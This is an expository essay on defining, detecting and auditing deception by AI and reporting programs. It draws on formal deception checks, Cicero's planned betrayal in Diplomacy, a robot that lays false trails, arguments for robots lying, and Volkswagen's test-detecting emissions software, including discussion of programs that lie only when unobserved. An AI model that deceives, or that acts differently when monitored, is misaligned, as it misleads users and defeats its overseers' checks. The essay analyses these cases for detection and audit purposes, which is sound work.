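The weak signaller also does little to mislead anyone. The opponent was 90 percent sure that the signaller was strong before the game began, and is still 90 percent sure after seeing it defend. The signaller has only avoided a retreat that would have revealed its weakness, which is closer to withholding information than to falsifying it. None of the three conditions requires the sender to have caused the false belief. Suppose a customer wrongly thinks that a shop gives its profits to charity, and would walk out if he knew the truth. A salesman who does know offers him a discount, and he buys a coat. The salesman intentionally caused the purchase, the customer acted on a false belief, and the salesman doesn't share that belief, so all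 three conditions hold even though the salesman never mentioned charity. The definition should also require that the sender produce or sustain the false belief.

### Checking every case

Sahbane and colleagues turned their definition into an automatic check. In words, it runs like this:

```
deceives(policy, honest_policy, claim):
    for every possible setting of the hidden facts:
        if  the sender intends the receiver's decision
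        and the receiver believes the claim
        and the sender does not believe the claim
        and the claim is false:
            return yes
    return no
```

They used the check during training. The signaller started with a policy known to be honest and switched to one with a higher reward only if the new policy passed. This led to the best honest policy in both of their games. They compared it with a cruder method, which trains the signaller as though its moves couldn't affect the receiver. That method also worked in the war game, where each type still has a move it prefers. In the number game that the switching reporter comes from, the reporter is rewarded only through the receiver's bets, so it learned nothing.

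Because the check goes through every setting, it can't miss a case of deception as Sahbane and colleagues define it. The war game has two settings and the number game has six, so this is quick. But each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of settings, so twenty such facts give about a million and a hundred give more than 10<sup>30</sup>. When there are too many to go through, they suggest testing a random sample, but that would probably miss a program that lies in only one setting in a million. The check also requires someone to supply a complete model of the game, including the payoffs and the receiver's policy, and to choose which claim to test, which nobody could do for a chatbot that talks to the public.

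### What the two versions do when the receiver stops listening

The check returns yes for the switching reporter. When X is 2 and Y is 1, the reporter sends 0 and the receiver bets on 0. The receiver would have bet differently if he had observed that X wasn't 0, so he falsely believes that X is 0. The reporter doesn't believe this, because it would have sent 1 if X had been 0. Sending the truth would have earned the reporter 1 instead of 2, but it would also have earned 2 if the receiver were certain to bet on 0 anyway, so the reporter intends the bet.

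This view removes one of the gaps we found when we applied the traditional view. The choosing version predicts the receiver's bet but doesn't represent what he believes. That hardly matters here, because on this view his belief consists in how he bets and how he would have bet.

However, the check takes a policy as its input, and both versions have the same policy, so it returns the same result for both. It would even return a positive result for the loose wire if someone supplied the payoffs. To distinguish the two versions, we have to change something in the world and see whether the reports change.

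Suppose the receiver stops listening and always bets on 1. No report can now affect the payoff. The fixed table still sends a false value whenever Y is 1. What the choosing version does depends on two details that I left open when I first described it. It needs some way to find out about the change, since its prediction that the receiver bets on the reported number is written into the code. We could replace that line with one that learns:

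```
predicted_bet(r):
    return the bet that has most often followed report r lately
```

The program also needs a rule for ties, because all three reports now have the same payoff. If it breaks ties in favour of the true value, it stops lying. If it picks the lowest number, it sends 0 every time, which is false in two rounds out of three and benefits nobody. Ward and colleagues need a similar assumption to prove that intentions read from behaviour match those read from an agent's own beliefs and payoffs. They assume that the agent always finds the best policy for the new conditions and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

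With both details filled in, the choosing version lies to get a certain bet and stops when lying can't achieve that. The fixed table keeps giving the same false statement even when it can't affect the bet.

The same test can separate two trained systems that look alike. Ward and colleagues apply it to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and programs trained on that version run to the right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these programs, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. Programs trained with coins in many places did go for the coin, though on a standard level you couldn't tell them from the first kind.

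Changing only one thing is harder with language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made it obvious what the text was about. Ward and colleagues also consider that it may have changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

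### Does the author's adapting count?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be just the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. The paper's main example is a mouse on an icy floor with cheese usually to its right. The mouse slips the wrong way one time in four. Given time to learn, it will change direction if the cheese is usually on the left instead, or if the ice makes it slip the wrong way more often than not.

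By this criterion, the choosing version with the learning line is an agent and the fixed table isn't, although their reports were identical until the receiver changed. The original choosing version falls somewhere in between, because someone has to edit its prediction, but it then computes the new reports itself.

A table can imitate this up to a point. With a third input that records whether the receiver is listening, a table with twelve entries could tell the truth whenever he isn't. It would pass the test we have just run, but only because its author had anticipated that test. It would still fail if the receiver began betting on the number below the reported one. An experimenter can try only a limited number of changes, and a big enough table could handle them all, so passing is evidence of an agent but not proof.

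Kenton and colleagues ask the same question about a thermostat and its designer. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so they don't count it as an agent. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. They say something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

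So the author's adapting counts, but the agent is the author and table together. If receivers had usually bet on the next number down, he would have filled in six different entries. Nobody would have bent the loose wire differently in response, so the wire isn't part of any such agent unless somebody keeps it for its profits. The author's adapting explains why the table has the entries it does, but not what the table will do next. If he has died or moved on to other work, the table will go on misleading receivers long after it has stopped being profitable. Someone who relies on the reports needs to know which parts of the system can still change.

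### A robot that lays a false trail

Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively* (2011), built a robot that chooses a false signal by predicting what its pursuer will conclude from it. In their story, a military base comes under attack, and a valuable robot has to hide in one of three corridors. A pursuer can search only one. Finding the robot is worth 10 to the pursuer and costs the robot 10, and the reverse holds if the pursuer looks in the wrong place. The robot's program works in these steps:

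1. It checks that its payoff depends heavily on what the pursuer does and that their interests conflict. If either condition fails, it doesn't deceive.
2. It finds the pursuer's choice that would hurt it most, which is searching the corridor where it is hiding.
3. It draws up the payoffs that it would like the pursuer to believe in, with that choice made to look worse and the others better.
4. For each false signal it could give, it estimates how likely the pursuer would then think each corridor is, and what payoffs the pursuer would expect as a result. It picks the signal that comes closest to the payoffs from step 3.
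5. It gives the signal and hides.

The first step works much like the test for intention. If the robot's model showed that the pursuer was certain to search the wrong corridor, the robot would not need to influence the pursuer's choice, so it would lay no trail.

In a simulation, the robot could leave a heat signature, a sound or visible tracks. The pursuer had some combination of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors at all. Before choosing a signal, the robot could ask up to three questions about the pursuer's sensors, and it always got true answers. It escaped 78 percent of the time with no questions and 95 percent with three. Even perfect deception would succeed only about 96 percent of the time if all eight combinations of sensors were equally common, because one pursuer in eight would notice nothing and have a one-in-three chance of guessing where the robot was.

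Wagner and Arkin also tried this with small wheeled robots. Coloured markers stood along the paths to the hiding places, and the hider learned which ones it usually knocked over on each path. It then laid a false trail by driving towards one hiding place, knocking over markers on the way, and turning off to hide in another. It escaped in 15 of 20 trials. A pursuer guessing at random would miss about 13 times in 20, so this result alone is weak evidence that the false trail worked. But the hider knocked over the wrong markers in 7 trials, which included all 5 failures. In the other 13 trials it knocked over the intended markers and escaped every time, which would happen by luck only about once in 200 attempts.

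Wagner and Arkin define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, a definition from biology that doesn't depend on intention. But their robot comes closer to what the traditional view requires than the choosing version does, because it selects its trail based on the false conclusion the pursuer will draw.

### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

The obvious objection to this view is that it attributes minds even to simple machines. A thermostat that switches on the heating acts as though it had observed that the room is cold, and it would act differently if its sensor registered warmth. By this definition of belief, the thermostat believes that the room is cold, and a lift door that stops closing believes that somebody is in the way.

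Defenders can reply that the definition doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, because it isn't an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, which Sahbane and colleagues adopt. But a few extra lines of code would make a thermostat an agent in that sense, and the definition would then credit it with beliefs and intentions. Once a day, it could try the heater both on and off for a few minutes and record which setting warms the room. It would adapt if someone rewired the heater, and it would leave the heater off if the room were certain to be warm anyway.

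Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but they think it fits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent that maximises its payoff. This is consistent with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which Kenton and colleagues summarise as the idea that we can usefully understand an agent's behaviour as an attempt to achieve some objective. How much we gain from such a description depends on the system. We gain almost nothing for a thermostat, because its wiring diagram is just as short, but a lot for the hiding robot, because "it wants the pursuer to think it went left" lets us predict which markers it will knock over in a new arrangement.

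That seems a good answer if we use these words only to predict and explain, but it is a poor basis for blame. We blame human liars partly because we think they understand what they are doing and could have chosen otherwise. The adaptive thermostat shows that a system can pass these tests without that understanding or ability to choose.

The test for intention may also be too strict for some purposes. In an earlier survey, also called *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. They don't require the system literally to have beliefs or goals. They think that, to reduce risk, we should ask whether its pattern of behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. One of their examples is Cicero, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances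 and betrayal. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

The fixed table is deceptive by Park and colleagues' question, because we would call a person a liar if he sent the same reports while knowing the true values, but it fails the test for intention. Someone who bets on the table's reports has good reason to prefer Park and colleagues' question, since he loses one bet in ten whether or not the program would have stopped lying under other conditions. The test for intention is useful when he wants to change the program's behaviour. If he stops rewarding false reports, the choosing version will stop sending them, but the table will keep sending them until somebody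 rewrites it.

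## What makes a reporting program honest

Someone who bets on a program's reports can ask whether the program is honest without settling what counts as "deception". Our working definition is that a program is honest if its reports follow its own record and don't depend on what it would gain from being believed. Each condition rules out programs that the other allows, so we need both.

Ignoring payoffs isn't enough to make a reporting program honest. Zack Davis's constant reporter takes in an outcome but returns "4" regardless of that outcome or the payoffs, so it is right only when the outcome is 4, which is one time in sixteen.

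A perfect record doesn't make a program honest either. Suppose the choosing version of the switching reporter runs where Y is always 0. A correct bet then always pays best, so the program sends X every time and its log is perfect, but it would send a false value the first time Y was 1.

| Reporter | Accurate? | Follows its record? | Ignores the payoff from being believed? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
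| Plain relay | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Faulty sensor | no, right 90% of the time | yes | yes | yes |
| Switching reporter, fixed table | no, right 90% of the time | no | yes, when it runs | no |
| Switching reporter, choosing version | no, right 90% of the time | no | no | no |
| Choosing version where Y is always 0 | yes | yes, so far | no | no |
| Constant reporter | no, right 6% of the time | no | yes | no |

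Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic Deception*, argues that definitions of AI deception based on observable behaviour don't consistently separate it from error, and that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty. Thormann concludes that we have to take a system's internal mechanisms into account. The working definition does this by referring to the record.

That makes it important to say what the record is. Suppose a programmer splits the choosing version into two programs. The first reads X and Y, works out which report has the highest payoff and stores it in a file. The second reads the file and sends the number it finds. The second program is as honest as the plain relay, since its reports always follow its record and it contains no payoffs, yet the receiver is no better off than before. So we have to judge the whole path from the facts a system takes in to the report it sends.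 The payoff from being believed must not affect any step, including the choice of which facts to look at. A file importer that skips its final check because the check might find failures isn't honest, even if it accurately reports that its record shows no failures.

A program's report can also be true but misleading. If a program has recorded two failed imports and reports only that there were no error messages, its report agrees with its record. The definition excludes this if the program selected the sentence for its effect, but not if a fixed rule produced it. The essay *a criteron for deception* instead proposes a test based on the statement's expected effect. A speaker deceives a listener if she expects her statement to make him more surprised to learn the truth as she understands it. She needn't intend this; it is enough that she uses a model of the world and a model of the listener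 to decide what to tell him.

The essay's example of an honest speaker is a patient who describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist. She expects him to form a view quite different from her own but closer to the truth, so she isn't deceiving him. By the same test, the file importer deceives the user if it predicts they will conclude that all ten files arrived.

But the test has the same weakness as Skyrms's measure of information. At a switch rate of 40 percent, a program with access to the receiver's probabilities would predict that a false report makes him less surprised by the truth, even though it also makes him bet on the wrong number. The test can't replace the working definition, but it is a useful addition because it covers misleading truths.

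### Goals that pay for accuracy

An honest reporter can have a goal, and can pursue it single-mindedly. Take a weather program whose record supports a 0.7 probability of rain. It reports some probability q and then loses points equal to the square of its error, which is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. Its expected loss is

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=0.21+(q-0.7)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q is 0.7, so the program does best by reporting exactly what its record supports. That gives it an expected loss of 0.21. Claiming rain is certain would raise the loss to 0.30, and hedging at 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

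Some rules look just as reasonable but reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the absolute error instead of the squared error. A program that believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports q then has an expected loss of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls steadily as q rises. The expected loss is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the program will say that rain is certain, even if whoever wrote the rule wanted only accurate forecasts.

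Now suppose the program is scored by squared error, but its owner also sells umbrellas and gives it a bonus of 0.2 times q, because people buy more umbrellas when they expect rain. The best report is then 0.8. In general, a bonus of b times q raises the best report by b/2, up to a maximum of 1, so even a small bonus for influencing the receiver slightly distorts every forecast below 1. The switching reporter is an extreme case, because its whole payoff comes from the receiver's bet.

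A program's honesty depends on whether its goal rewards accuracy or what the receiver does. These can be hard to separate in practice. We can check a forecast of rain against the weather, but for many questions somebody has to judge the answer, and a program that scores points when the judge believes it is rewarded for being believed. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* gives an example from experiments with language models whose goal was to be evaluated as truthful. Agents might deceive even to achieve that goal.

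The argument for squared error also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. If a program announces that a bank will certainly fail, and this makes customers withdraw so much money that the bank does fail, the forecast will be accurate and get a perfect score.

### Honesty that lasts only while it pays

The weather program reports its real probability because that minimises its loss, which may seem a poor sort of honesty. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who wouldn't notice, because it is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. A program doesn't need moral credit, but we do need to know whether its honesty will last. The shopkeeper's might not, because he might well overcharge a stranger who could never tell anyone.

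The weather program is in a better position than the shopkeeper, because its score doesn't depend on anyone's trust. It would report 0.7 whether people believed it, ignored it or no one was there. The choosing version is more like the shopkeeper, since it sends the truth only when doing so leads to the best-paying bet.

A sensible test of honesty is whether a program's reports to a receiver would change with what it could gain from him, while the program itself, including its goal, stays the same. The weather program would report something else if we changed its scoring rule, but that doesn't make it dishonest, since the plain relay would also report something else if we changed its code. By this test the weather program is honest and the choosing version is not, even in a place where Y is always 0.

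The answer then depends on where the scoring rule is. If the rule is written into the program, replacing it produces a different program. But if the program pursues whatever its owner currently rewards, the rule is outside the program. The same program will start to report certainty if the owner switches from squared error to plain error, and it will start to exaggerate if he adds the umbrella bonus. We can trust its reports as long as we can check what he is rewarding. A forecaster that learned from squared error in training but no longer receives any score will keep reporting as it learned to, much as the fixed table keeps misreporting after its false entries are no longer rewarded.

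### When silence gives the answer away

A reporter can also serve its goal by withholding information. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this can fail completely, because a receiver who understands the situation will work out what the silence means.

Suppose a product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. A reporter knows the quality and can either prove it to a buyer or say nothing, but it can't lie. The buyer tries to guess the quality, and the reporter's payoff is the buyer's guess. If the buyer treats silence as no information, he guesses the average, 2.5. A reporter with a product of quality 3 or 4 then does better by disclosing it. Once the buyer realises this, he takes silence to mean 1 or 2, and the reasoning continues:

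| Buyer's guess after silence | Who gains by disclosing | What silence now means |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 and 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | nobody | 1 |

In the end, the buyer assumes the worst whenever the reporter is silent, and so learns the quality of every product. The reporter isn't trying to inform him and withholds whatever it profits from withholding, yet he ends up with no false belief. *a criteron for deception* gives the example of a résumé that says its author came in the "top 400" of a national competition. He probably came 301st or lower, since otherwise he would have written "top 300".

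A database that refuses to answer some questions has to prevent this kind of reasoning, so it also refuses some harmless ones. The seller's program can't do the same, because the quality of every above-average product is worth disclosing.

The result holds only if the buyer knows that the reporter has the facts, can disclose them at no cost, can't lie, and benefits from a high guess. If he thinks there is an even chance that the reporter doesn't know the quality, silence may just mean that it doesn't know, and his best guess after silence is about 2.17. A reporter that knows the quality is 2 then gains by staying silent, and one that knows it is 1 gains more than a point. The buyer's guess is right on average, but he overrates the worst products even though nobody has told him anything false. A user who receives eight file names from an importer is in a similar position if he doesn't know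 whether the importer tracks failures.

Silence also misleads receivers who don't think the problem through. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple sender–receiver game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* and found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

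The product example shows how trusting receivers encourage silence. If three buyers in four guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, and the fourth reasons correctly, the average guess after silence is 2.25. A reporter with a product of quality 2 will therefore also stay silent, although it would disclose the quality if all the buyers reasoned correctly.

Under a strict reading of the working definition, a reporter that discloses only what helps it is not honest, because it decides whether to speak by looking at what the receiver will do. That seems too harsh for a job applicant who leaves a bad exam result off his résumé, since employers expect him to present his best side, but it seems right for an importer that lists only some of the successes when asked "Which files came in?" The difference is whether the receiver has good reason to take the report as complete. If he does, he will take an omission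 to mean that there was nothing more to report, so the definition should treat the omission as a report too. The applicant can stay honest as long as he doesn't say or imply that his list is complete.

### Lies under a published rule

Suppose a lying database displays a notice that some of its answers may be false. Whether it still deceives anyone depends on how much the notice reveals and on which definition of deception we use.

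Suppose an illness affects one person in a hundred. If a user knows that the illness is on the secret list and that the database always answers "no" for listed illnesses, he learns nothing from a "no", and his estimate stays at 1 percent. If the notice is vague and he thinks there is an even chance that the illness is on the list, a "no" lowers his estimate to about half a percent. So a vague notice reduces the misleading effect but doesn't remove it. A user who never reads the notice simply believes the "no".

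On the traditional view, deception depends on what the people who run the database intend. If they publish the full rule so that nobody will take a denial at face value, they want users to stay ignorant but not to believe anything false, so they aren't trying to deceive. If they bury the notice in the terms of service and count on people not reading it, they are trying to deceive. The traditional view leaves some room to say that they lie in either case, because philosophers disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, about whether lying is always a form of deceiving. But on Thomas Carson's definition, a liar has to vouch for what he says, and people who give clear notice aren't vouching for the denials.

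For those who define deception by its misleading effect, whether the database deceives depends on the user. It misleads a user who trusts the denial, but not one whose probabilities don't change. On the functional version of this view, it also matters why the database lies instead of refusing. If the administrator chose lying because users would notice a refusal but not a false "no", then the false answers have the function of misleading, despite the notice.

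Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, a sender deceives only if it intends the receiver's decision, which they test by its behaviour. Suppose an insurer is certain to treat the patient as healthy whatever the database reports. The censor would still lie, because it checks what the log of past answers implies and not what the insurer does. By this test it doesn't intend the insurer's decision, so it doesn't deceive even an insurer who has never heard of the rule. That seems wrong for the uninformed insurer, who ends up with a false belief because of a false answer that someone designed to keep him from the truth.

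An announcement doesn't help every receiver. A user who knows the database's full rule and list can tell exactly which denials to ignore. But someone who knows the switching reporter's full policy still can't see Y, so he can allow for its false reports only on average, as receivers in signalling games do.

The published rule also makes the database harder to call dishonest. To users who know the rule, "no" means "no, or I can't tell you", much like a servant's polite "Madam is not at home", so the answer is consistent with the record even when the patient is ill. But these users learn no more from it than from a refusal. When there is only one secret to keep, lying hides more than refusing only from people who don't know the rule, and the database isn't honest with them.

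### Motives that outrank the truth

In *Reasoning About Deceit*, the computer scientist Will Bridewell and the philosopher Alistair Isaac explain deception by how a speaker ranks his goals. They say ordinary speech follows standing norms, such as being truthful, polite, brief and relevant. These norms can conflict, and a speaker tries to satisfy as many as he can, giving priority to those he ranks highest. He deceives when he ranks some other goal, which they call an ulterior motive, above the standing norms. A dishonest car salesman, for instance, ranks selling the car above being truthful.

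Suppose a car salesman says, "These wheels are in great condition." He may know that they are bad, in which case he is lying. He may have no idea, which Bridewell and Isaac call bullshitting. Or the wheels may be fine and he may be drawing attention away from the engine, which is paltering. A customer should respond differently in each case, and their paper *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* argues that a program that detects deception must therefore identify its type. In all three cases the salesman has an ulterior motive. That motive need not be an intention to deceive, and his statement need not be false, or even something he believes is false.

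We can restate the difference between an honest reporter and a switching one in these terms:

```
Honest reporter:      1. be truthful            2. get the best payoff
Switching reporter:   1. get the best payoff    2. be truthful
```

The honest reporter and the switching reporter have the same two goals, truth and payoff, in opposite order. The honest reporter's first rule allows only one report about X, so the payoff never affects what it reports. The switching reporter is the choosing version described earlier, with a rule that favours the true value only when several reports tie for the highest payoff.

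The original choosing version has no such tie-break, and so has no norm of truthfulness for its payoff to override. Whether it deceives on this account depends on whether the norm has to be inside the program. If it does, a program without the norm could never deceive, and it seems odd that leaving out a line of code could rule out deception. It makes more sense to say that the norm belongs to the exchange, just as a car salesman is supposed to tell the truth about the wheels whether or not he has ever cared about the truth.

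Bridewell and Isaac think that it is sometimes good to override truthfulness, and that robots that work with people will need to be able to do it. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, they mention compliments on a colleague's haircut and casual talk about sports teams, where the friendly interest matters more than whether the statement is true. They also defend tripling your estimate of how long a complex job will take, which they call the Scotty Principle after the engineer in *Star Trek*. This makes you look efficient if you finish early, and it keeps your supervisor from making plans that a small delay would ruin.

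In a more serious case from Isaac, a murderer asks a robot where his intended victim is. A robot that can't lie can at best stay silent, while one that can lie could send him the wrong way. Isaac makes a similar point about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its crew. In his reading, HAL breaks down under the strain of keeping the mission's real purpose secret, and a computer that knew how to deceive could have kept the crew from finding out.

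The murderer is a strong case for lying, because silence might give the victim away and most people think a murderer has no right to a true answer. The Scotty Principle is a weaker case. A supervisor who knows about it will divide the estimate by three, which removes the safety margin. An engineer who said "probably ten days, but allow thirty" would give the same protection without misleading anyone. HAL could have told the crew that it wasn't allowed to discuss part of the mission, though like any refusal, this would have revealed that there was something to discuss.

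When the interviewer asked why a program that deliberately gives us false beliefs shouldn't alarm us, Bridewell replied that nobody has to believe a robot. People can weigh the source and the content, as they do with a salesperson. But the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were also free to doubt what they saw, and many didn't doubt it enough. Some users are less able to doubt than others. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a principle from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council that designers shouldn't make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it plain that the robots are machines. They call this a step in the right direction but want more detailed guidance.

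Programmers who accept Bridewell and Isaac's case also have to decide which motives can justify a lie. In his work on robots that reason about when to be dishonest, Wagner (2016) describes a logical account of lying in which Chiaki Sakama and colleagues separate offensive from defensive lies by the liar's intention. Misdirecting the murderer would presumably be defensive. But a receiver sees only the report, not the intention behind it. If he knows that a robot will lie to him for his own good, he has to discount its reassurances when he most needs them, such as when he asks whether his illness is serious.

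### How people judged three robots

The study of 498 people mentioned earlier, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), gives some support to the idea that a good motive can excuse a robot's lie. In its first story, a robot tells Maria, an elderly woman, that her dead husband is still alive. In the second, a shop robot acts as though it is in pain while helping a colleague move something heavy. In the third, a housekeeping robot secretly records the guests in a rented holiday home. Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

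| What the robot did | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Share who thought nobody else deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied about the dead husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | 79% |
| Acted as though in pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75% |
| Secretly recorded guests | −74.6 | 78.3 | 20% |

Participants found the lie and the faked pain about equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie. This fits Bridewell and Isaac's account, on which calling something deceptive doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Asked how they would justify the lie to Maria, 64 participants mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. Only 10 thought nothing could justify it, compared with 58 for the secret recording. But opinions about the lie varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many participants must have disapproved of it.

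The secret recording was the only case in which most participants thought that someone besides the robot had been deceptive. They usually named the property's owner or manager (111 people) and much less often the programmer or creator (16). The tool argument also implies that the owner is responsible, since the owner is the one with a use for the recordings.

The study can't show that people object to concealment more than to lying in general. Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in many other ways, including who gained from the deception. When the researchers asked participants which behaviour they had been judging, only 60 to 72 percent in each group clearly named the intended one. A guest who finds out that a robot has been filming him may also be angry about the filming itself. To separate the effect of the filming from that of the concealment, the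 researchers would have needed another story in which the robot filmed the guests openly.

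## How to tell an honest program from one with no reason to lie yet

Suppose an auditor checks a thousand past reports against the facts and finds them all true. An honest program would produce that record, but so would the choosing version of the switching reporter if Y had always been 0 and the truth had always served its goal best. To tell them apart, the auditor has to find or create situations where the two would send different reports.

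### How many checks it takes

The switching reporter lies one time in ten, so a check of one random report finds nothing wrong with probability 0.9. If the auditor makes several independent checks, he multiplies these probabilities:

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35\qquad 0.9^{28}\approx 0.052\qquad 0.9^{29}\approx 0.047$$

If a program lies on one check in ten, a tester who runs ten checks will miss every lie 35 percent of the time, and needs 29 checks to bring that below 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is 3 divided by the rate at which the program lies. A program that lies one time in a hundred takes 299 checks, and one that lies one time in a thousand takes about 3,000.

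How much a clean result should reassure a buyer also depends on what he believed beforehand. Suppose half the programs on the market are honest and the other half switch to lying on one check in ten. After ten clean checks, there is still a 26 percent chance that his program is one that switches. After 29, the chance is just under 5 percent.

All of this assumes that the program lies as often in the rounds the auditor checks as in the others. Suppose instead that Y is 1 exactly when nobody is checking. He could then check half of all rounds for a year and find nothing, while every report in the other half was false. Disguising his checks would help him more than adding to them. If the program fails to recognise one check in ten, each check has a one in ten chance of exposing a lie, and 29 checks are again enough. If it fails to recognise only one in a hundred, he needs 299.

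He can also pick the rounds to check after the program has sent its reports, since a later choice can't affect an earlier report. This works for bets on X as long as somebody keeps a record of X, but not for car exhaust, which nobody can measure once it has blown away.

### Errors that come only when a lie pays

Finding errors doesn't show that a program is dishonest, because random checks would find them as often in the faulty sensor as in the switching reporter. But the sensor errs equally often at both values of Y, while the switching reporter errs only when Y is 1, so an auditor who can see Y can tell them apart by checking rounds where Y is 1. One such check exposes the switching reporter's lie. Errors in three out of three checks nearly rule out the sensor, which would produce that result only one time in a thousand. A program that lied in only some of those rounds would take longer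 to catch, because its errors would look more like the sensor's.

The comparison shows that the errors come when they would serve a goal, but not why. The loose wire that shifts the reading whenever Y is 1 would give the same result as the switching reporter. In practice, the auditor often can't see Y or doesn't know what the program's equivalent of Y is. Regulators were in that position with Volkswagen's diesel cars.

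### The Volkswagen software

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States or Europe, the model has to pass an emissions test in a laboratory. The car stays in place on a chassis dynamometer while its wheels turn, and a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. The rules are public, so anyone can repeat the test, but carmakers also know exactly what it will look like.

Volkswagen struggled to limit its diesel engines' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful pollutants. A diesel engine emits less NOx if it recirculates some of its exhaust, but it then produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company had to meet a standard of 120,000. James Liang, a Volkswagen diesel engineer, later admitted that he and others had realised in about 2006 that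 their new engine couldn't satisfy both customers and the American emissions limits, and had planned software to cheat the tests.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed how the software worked. They used firmware, the code stored in the engine's computer, along with technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. Bosch made the computer and wrote its code, and Volkswagen set the constants for each model. One signal, which the documents call the "acoustic condition", determined whether the car ran in test mode. Simplified, the logic was:

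```
when the engine starts:
    if temperatures and air pressure are within wide limits:
        test_mode = on

while the car is running:
    if too much time has passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator
    or the engine has turned too many times
    or the car has strayed from every stored test profile:
        test_mode = off until the next start
```

Each stored profile was a pair of curves giving the minimum and maximum distance a car could have covered at each moment of one official test. A car on an ordinary trip soon fell outside every profile. The earliest firmware versions had no profiles, versions from 2007 had five, and later ones had seven. Some firmware from December 2014, when California's regulators were already investigating the company, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still on a dynamometer.

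The software stayed in test mode until something ruled out a test. It could therefore mistake a normal trip for a test, which did the company little harm, but was unlikely to mistake a test for a normal trip. General Motors had used a much cruder version of this idea in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so when a driver turned it on, the software switched to a fuel mixture that produced too much carbon monoxide.

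In Volkswagen's cars, leaving test mode changed how the engine injected fuel and, in many models, how much exhaust gas it recirculated. Over the years, Bosch's documents linked the test-mode signal to more systems, including the soot filter. Contag and colleagues searched 926 firmware images and found a potential defeat device in 406.

Road tests exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. It expected the cars to pass and hoped to show Europeans that diesels could be clean. The researchers drove two Volkswagens and a BMW, and both Volkswagens emitted far more NOx than they had in the laboratory. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, these 2014 findings led regulators to demand an explanation.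 In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation that month. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States. Those with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times. Worldwide, about 11 million cars had such software.

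### A true reading of an untypical car

The software reduced the car's NOx emissions on the dynamometer without altering the readings. The laboratory instruments worked properly, so an auditor who compared every reading with the exhaust would have found no errors. The readings misled people who took them as evidence of how much the car emitted on the road.

It was therefore true but misleading, much like the output of Davis's selective reporter, which passed on only real outcomes but gave a wrong idea of how common each was. The regulators needed readings from occasions the carmaker hadn't been able to prepare for, and more accurate instruments wouldn't have helped.

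American law defines a defeat device as part of a car's design that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. It makes exceptions for conditions that the official test largely covers, for starting the engine, for protecting the vehicle from damage or accident, and for emergency vehicles. This definition avoids most of the argument about what counts as deception because it doesn't mention anyone's intentions. The device doesn't have to recognise a test either, so a timer that turns the controls off after half an hour can qualify.

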